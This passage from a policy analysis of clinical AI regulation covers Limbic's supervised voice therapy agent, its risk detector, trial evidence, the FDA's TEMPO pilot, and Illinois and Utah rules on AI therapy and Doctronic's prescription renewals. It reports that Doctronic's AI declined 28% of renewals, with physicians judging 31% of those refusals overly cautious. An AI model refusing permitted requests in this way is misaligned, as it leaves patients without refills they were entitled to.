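How much this matters depends on how quickly an error does harm. If the agent keeps encouraging a widower to plan more activities when his main problem is grief, a clinician who reads the transcripts can change the plan a week later with little harm done. But if a reply deepens a patient's despair at midnight, a review the next morning may be too late. Limbic relies on real-time alerts for such cases, which help only if the software detects the danger and a clinician is free to respond.

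A doctor can predict what UpDoc's insulin app will do from the rules she chose, but Unpacked's clinicians can set only the direction of treatment and cannot predict the replies. Nobody could realistically approve each sentence in advance during a phone call, and the only check before the patient hears a reply is automated.

Trainee therapists see patients alone and discuss the sessions with a supervisor later, and few people would call that unsupervised care. This precedent supports Limbic's model of reviewing therapy afterwards, as long as the agent can recognise a crisis about as well as a trainee can. Whether it can is uncertain from the company's published results.

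### How good is the risk detector?

Limbic tested the part that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or of danger to others on a set of 2,626 messages. Innolitics reports an F1 score of 0.69. This measure combines two others. *Recall* is the share of truly risky messages that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged messages that are truly risky:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

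A perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.69 is compatible with very different detectors:

| Recall | Precision | Missed out of 100 risky messages | False alarms out of 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 5 | 46 |
| 69% | 69% | 31 | 31 |
| 54% | 95% | 46 | 5 |

The detector in the top row is by far the best for safety, because a false alarm takes some of a clinician's time, while a miss could lead to a death. Limbic may well have tuned its detector that way, but the F1 score alone cannot confirm it, so a regulator should ask for recall and precision separately.

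Precision also falls when real danger is rare, as it should be in a service that excludes people with suicidal thoughts. Suppose patients send 10,000 messages, of which 20 are risky. A detector that flags 95% of the risky messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would catch 19 and raise about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in ten would be real. At the November meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts, so clinicians could still overlook many risky messages even if the detector is tuned to flag nearly all of them.

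The risk to a patient is smaller than the miss rate per message suggests, since someone in crisis will usually say more than one worrying thing. If the detector caught each of three such remarks independently with a probability of 69%, it would miss all three about 3% of the time. In practice, it would tend to miss several remarks from the same patient, because someone who speaks indirectly, perhaps about being a burden to his daughter, may do so throughout the call.

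### Limbic's trial

The main published evidence behind Unpacked is a trial in *Nature Medicine*. In it, 227 volunteers who reported problems such as low mood or worry each had an unscripted session with a licensed human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's control layer, according to the company's summary by Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

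Twenty-two clinicians trained in cognitive behavioural therapy then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge human therapists. Sessions with the control layer averaged 4.5, and sessions with the bare models averaged 3.2. The models with the control layer also outscored the human therapists. About three-quarters of these models' sessions exceeded a score that only the top tenth of human sessions reached.

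The bare models differed in quality, but with the control layer they performed about equally well. This suggests that Limbic could change models, at least among the four it tested, without greatly affecting the quality of therapy. That is useful evidence for a regulator, because the company that supplies a model can replace it at any time. All four models are now old, and current models might do considerably better without the layer, so the 1.3-point gap may no longer hold.

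The trial shows that the system can conduct a session that experts admire, but not that patients recover. Each volunteer had only one session, none reported being at risk of harming themselves, and the raters judged the transcripts, not the volunteers' later health. The experts clearly preferred the AI to the human therapists, but the volunteers gave the two statistically indistinguishable scores. Several of the researchers, including Harper, work for Limbic.

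Unpacked also differs from what the researchers tested. The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* describes the trial as a test of text-based therapy, whereas Medicare patients speak to a voice agent. Fierce Healthcare mentions another Limbic study, which found that voice strengthened the bond between patient and agent. But voice also adds a source of error, since the software may mishear a patient who speaks softly or has had a stroke.

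Rollwage and colleagues also studied 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used a Limbic app. Some used it for general wellbeing in North America, and others were NHS patients in the UK who were also seeing a human therapist. Among users with the most exposure to the control layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Recovery is closer to what a patient would want to know about, but the layer is most active when someone works through a structured exercise. People with the energy and motivation to do that may have been more likely to recover anyway.

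### The Therabot trial

A Dartmouth team tested the effect on symptoms more directly in a randomised trial of a chatbot called Therabot, published in NEJM AI in 2025. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, described it to the advisory committee. The team's first models, trained on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training conversations by hand. According to the FDA's minutes, patients' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly in the trial.

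The trial included far more human supervision than a commercial service is likely to provide. A classifier looked for signs of crisis and offered ways to get help, much as Limbic's software does. Staff also read every message in close to real time and stepped in when they thought a patient needed it. The result is good evidence that a closely supervised language model can relieve symptoms, but it doesn't show much about how safe the model is when clinicians read only some of the conversations.

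Therabot's trial measured symptoms, and Limbic's compared AI with human therapists. The main gap is that neither tested whether older patients with diagnosed depression get better, and stay safe, over a full course of phone therapy with the amount of supervision Unpacked provides.

Trainum told the same meeting that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That seems too strong, given Jacobson's randomised trial. A fairer claim would be that nobody had yet shown it could do so without intensive monitoring.

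### The case for early access

Supporters of TEMPO argue that insurers and the FDA want evidence from real patients, but a company cannot easily collect it until it may sell the product and someone will pay for it. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. At the November meeting, Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H said that insurers did not yet cover standalone conversational tools. ACCESS provides the payment, and TEMPO provides the legal permission. FDA (2026) presents the TEMPO pilot as a way to learn how digital devices perform in real settings.

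The alternative for many patients is no therapy. Limbic says that 73% of providers in Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, cannot take new patients. Others already confide in general AI assistants, with no clinician watching and no one reporting the results. A service that excludes the patients at highest risk, employs clinicians and must report to the FDA looks like an improvement on that. The pilot is also small enough for the agency to follow each maker closely, and it fits the committee's advice to begin with clinician oversight.

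### The case against

The committee also wanted robust comparisons before sale, and TEMPO postpones them. Its published terms call for performance goals and a statistical plan but do not require a control group. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people tend to join a service when they feel worst, so their symptom scores would usually fall somewhat even if the therapy did nothing. Suppose 45 of every 100 Unpacked patients recover. If 40 would have recovered anyway, the service helped five recover, but if only 15 would have, it helped 30. Data from Unpacked's patients alone could not distinguish these cases.

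Medicare will publish providers' results in a directory, adjusted for how ill their patients were, according to FDA slides. That will allow a rough comparison with other services. Limbic could produce a better comparison with little extra effort. It proposes to find patients through claims data, so it could invite them in random order and compare those already in treatment with those not yet invited. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, described a similar staged design to the committee. As with a waiting list, a weakness is that the people waiting would get nothing from the service, but the design would be much more informative than no comparison.

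Critics also doubt that the FDA can oversee these products adequately. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, asked the committee how an understaffed agency could monitor products that change often. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He also warned that companies might use an authorisation to defend themselves against patients they had harmed. TEMPO participants have no authorisation to cite, although a company could still point to its selection for TEMPO.

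According to *You Better Move Fast* (Newberger, 2025), it is also unclear whether the FDA has the statutory power to treat similar devices differently. A company outside the pilot would need authorisation before offering an almost identical product to the same patients. The FDA could answer that it is only choosing where to enforce the law, as it does under its policies on wellness products. But those policies cover every product of a certain kind, whereas TEMPO covers only the companies the agency selects.

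The pilot seems justified for learning how a supervised service works and what goes wrong. It is harder to justify as a substitute for a controlled trial, especially since the FDA already expects well-controlled trials for conventional therapy software used alongside usual care. If the FDA authorised Limbic's product on pilot data alone, it would be holding that product to a lower standard than conventional software, which is more predictable.

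### Where Unpacked fits on the FDA's grid

Innolitics places Unpacked in the "supervised action" band of the FDA's proposed risk grid and rates the consequences of a wrong output as limited. It thinks they might be moderate without the long list of exclusions.

Unpacked is placed correctly on supervision if clinicians review sessions as Limbic describes. If each clinician had 900 patients and read only summaries, it would operate much closer to the autonomous end. The grid has no position between supervised and autonomous, so the number of patients per clinician matters here too.

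"Limited" looks too low for the consequences. The exclusions rely on what Limbic knows about patients when they join, but a depressed patient can become suicidal later. Unpacked is also for "clinically significant" depression, which includes more than mild cases. The FDA intends to place each function of a device separately, and Unpacked arguably has two, delivering therapy and deciding whether to alert a human. Limited or moderate consequences seem right for the therapy, because a badly chosen exercise would usually just waste a week. The alert function belongs near the severe end, because a patient who needs help at night may have no other contact with a clinician.

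## What human involvement do US state laws require in AI therapy and prescribing?

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, but states decide who may practise medicine, pharmacy or psychotherapy. They license professionals, define what each profession may do and discipline members who break the rules. FDA authorisation therefore does not determine whether a product may treat somebody without a licensed human. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods on the clearance of UpDoc's insulin app, predicts that clinical AI will remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because of state rules on the practice of medicine.

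Illinois and Utah have taken opposite approaches. Illinois bars AI from talking to therapy clients, no matter how strong the evidence for a product is. Utah suspends some licensing rules for selected companies and allows doctors to do less review as results come in.

### The Illinois therapy law

Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*) in August 2025. Under the Act, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

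The Act also restricts the professionals themselves. They may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

Review by a professional affects only the ban on recommendations and plans. The other bans apply however closely the therapist supervises. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so the ban applies even to a chatbot that does nothing more than that.

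A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. She may also use it to keep records and therapy notes, to find referrals, and to analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, which she must review. She remains fully responsible for everything the software does. Before using AI for this kind of support with recorded or transcribed sessions, she must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the degree of harm.

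The enacted Illinois law allows AI to draft a treatment plan that the therapist then approves. The Illinois House Democrats' press release on the bill, *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), describes a stricter rule, under which therapists cannot use AI to make treatment plans.

### Would Illinois allow a supervised Tool C?

It would almost certainly be illegal in Illinois for a company to offer Tool C, the therapy chatbot, even if a psychologist read each transcript the next morning and adjusted the treatment. The company could argue that the psychologist "conducts" the therapy by directing it, but she would still be allowing AI to communicate directly with clients. A supervised service such as Limbic's Unpacked would face the same objection.

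| Version of Tool C | Likely position in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Treats patients with no professional involved | Illegal |
| Talks to patients, and a psychologist reviews the sessions afterwards | Illegal, because the AI communicates directly with clients |
| Drafts messages that a psychologist edits and sends herself | Arguable, because the drafts are themselves part of therapeutic communication |
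| Drafts a treatment plan for a psychologist to approve | Legal |
| Listens to a human therapist's session and estimates the client's mood | Illegal, even with consent |

The ban on detecting mental states could also prohibit a safety feature that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and alerts a human. Such a feature arguably detects a mental state, and the Act has no exception for emergencies. The legislature may have had commercial emotion-recognition products in mind, but the wording is broader.

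It is unclear how the Act applies to psychiatrists, because its definition of "licensed professional" leaves out physicians. Read literally, the Act would bar psychiatrists from providing therapy at all, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. It probably meant to leave the regulation of physicians to other laws. If so, the restrictions on professionals' use of AI would not apply to a psychiatrist who supervised Tool C, but the company would still have to explain how a human was conducting the therapy.

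The Act applies to some products that the FDA does not actively regulate. A wellbeing app that promises to reduce stress arguably offers a service to "improve" mental health, even if it makes no medical claim. The Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but a chatbot that regularly responds to one person's problems is hard to classify as self-help material. A company that sells a general assistant for writing and coding has a better defence, because it does not offer therapy.

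### Nevada and Utah

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, resembles the Illinois law. It bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide professional mental health care, and largely limits providers' use of AI to administrative work. Utah's H.B. 452 of the same year permits mental health chatbots and regulates their interactions with users. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the law also gave companies "a defined path" to offer them.

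The table compares the Illinois and Utah rules, including the terms on which Utah lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions.

| Rule | What it bans | What users must be told | What a human must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | AI therapy without a licensed professional; direct therapeutic communication; detecting emotions | That a therapist will use AI with recorded sessions, and why | Recommendations and treatment plans |
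| Utah H.B. 452 | Some uses of personal information | That the chatbot is AI | No general requirement to approve replies |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances | That they are dealing with AI, how it uses their data, and how to complain | Every renewal at first; later, only cases the AI passes to a doctor |

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

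Utah's AI office can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. It has also used this power for mental health. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions an earlier agreement with ElizaChat for an app that schools can offer to teenagers.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits the state's licensing division not to act against Doctronic, a health chatbot company, for using AI to renew prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement dates from October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026.

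A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions for a more recent version of the prescription. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The approved list has about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It includes common antidepressants such as sertraline, so Doctronic can decide whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant she already takes. Tool A, the antidepressant adviser, makes a related decision.

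The original agreement reduced the doctors' part in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the AI office's approval before it can move to phase two. Under the old rule, experience with blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which does not match the signed agreement.

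Seven months after the January announcement, the pilot was still in phase one. Its 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision from the AI office. It is unclear whether the office granted an extension.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended. The state refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill. That was a good answer about phase one, but the board was mainly worried about renewals without such review. The board and the AI office have since formed a working group.

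### Does the evidence justify less review?

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician examined. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of these cases. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would query about 65 of those, and about 22 would have neither physician's support.

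The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who were wrongly turned away, but it would make the earlier agreement rates less relevant, because the reviewers checked a more cautious version.

These figures probably overstate how well the software performs. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. A renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it, which is a lenient standard. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that doctors accept some wrong advice when they see it before deciding. The American College of Physicians told the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use.

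Reviewers also work from the information the AI has gathered. The state concedes in its memorandum that a dispensing record can omit recent laboratory results or a new diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant. If the patient does not mention the diagnosis, the AI and the reviewer may both miss it and reach the same decision. The office nevertheless recommended against requiring access to full records, noting that many Utah adults have no regular doctor and that pharmacists can already give emergency refills without full records. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document why any patient declines.

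A sample of 250 is also small for finding rare errors. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 200, the chance that 250 reviewed renewals contain none is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%. The second phase's 1,000 renewals would almost certainly include such a mistake, since the chance of none is below 1%, but the patient may already have the pills before a reviewer sees the mistake. In phase three, reviewers check 5% of renewals, so an average of 20 such mistakes would occur by the time one was reviewed.

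Shrinking review still has an advantage over a fixed rule, because the company must produce evidence before it gains independence. How well this works depends on the pass mark. Doctronic's agreement names physician agreement as a benchmark but does not give a figure. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, for psychiatric refills, requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in its first phase, compared with about 22 at Doctronic's initial agreement rate of 91%.

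ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a Utah pilot that goes beyond refills, in which Nolla Health's software prescribes topical acne treatments for new patients. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. For the next 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a sample is checked weekly. The advance review is shorter than Doctronic's, even though choosing a first treatment is harder than renewing one. The lower stakes may justify that, since the software can select only preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne.

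### Who answers for an automated refill?

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has read the request. The AI office says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a provider who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient, so the name ensures less accountability than it seems to.

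Patients keep their right to sue. In May the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either insure themselves against malpractice claims or buy insurance that covers AI.

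### Does federal law override the states?

Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act stops states from imposing device safety or effectiveness requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this provision differently depending on how a device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let an injured patient sue over a device with 510(k) clearance, mainly because that process tests equivalence to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked similar claims about a device with premarket approval, which involves a full federal review of safety and effectiveness.

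Under FDA regulations, section 521 also does not displace state licensing requirements for medicine and related professions. Illinois could therefore argue that its Act regulates who may conduct therapy and leaves device design to the FDA.

The maker of an FDA-authorised Tool C could reply that a ban on AI talking to clients makes the product impossible to use as authorised, and so is effectively a device requirement. This argument would be stronger if the FDA had set its own supervision conditions, such as weekly session review by a clinician. Unpacked's maker could hardly use it, because the FDA has only agreed not to enforce certain rules, which leaves little for Illinois to contradict. The Illinois Act seems likely to survive challenges from makers of products with no authorisation or only a 510(k), and would be more vulnerable to a challenge from the maker of a product with premarket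 approval.

Utah, like any state, cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the questions of whether the software is a device and whether it needed FDA permission first. Utah's AI office accepts that its agreements do not override the FDA. However, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

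The federal status of Doctronic's software could change between phases. In phase one, it makes recommendations to a physician who has time to consider them, so it might qualify as exempt decision support if the physician can check the basis for them. Once it sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, it replaces the physician's decision and would no longer fit the exemption. A separate federal rule requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law, which is one reason the physician's name matters. A court might still question whether a physician who never saw the request issued the prescription.

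### Should the law require a licensed human?

Barbara Hernandez, an Illinois legislator who backed the Act, compared a chatbot therapist to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training. A licence shows that its holder has met a training standard, and the state can revoke it. A licensing rule covers clinicians as well as manufacturers, and it is easier to enforce than a test of quality because an official only needs to establish who conducted the session.

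The main objection to the Illinois Act is that it bars a company from offering Tool C even if the company tests it and employs psychologists to supervise it, but largely leaves unregulated a general assistant whose maker never calls it therapy. Device law also largely leaves such assistants unregulated. This gap is a reason to extend some duties to general assistants, but it does not show that Tool C is safe. The objection is more persuasive about evidence, because the Act would not let a supervised chatbot speak to clients even after an excellent trial.

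Another possibility is to hold the software to a professional standard. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. Utah's phases are a modest version of this idea, since the software works under supervision before it works independently.

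The same approach would need changes for therapy, because nobody can approve each reply in a spoken conversation. In a first phase, therapists could listen to Tool C's calls live and interrupt when necessary, much as staff monitored messages in the Therabot trial. They could switch to reviewing recordings only after the software had proved reliable at recognising crises. Illinois would have to amend its ban on direct communication before the first phase could begin there.
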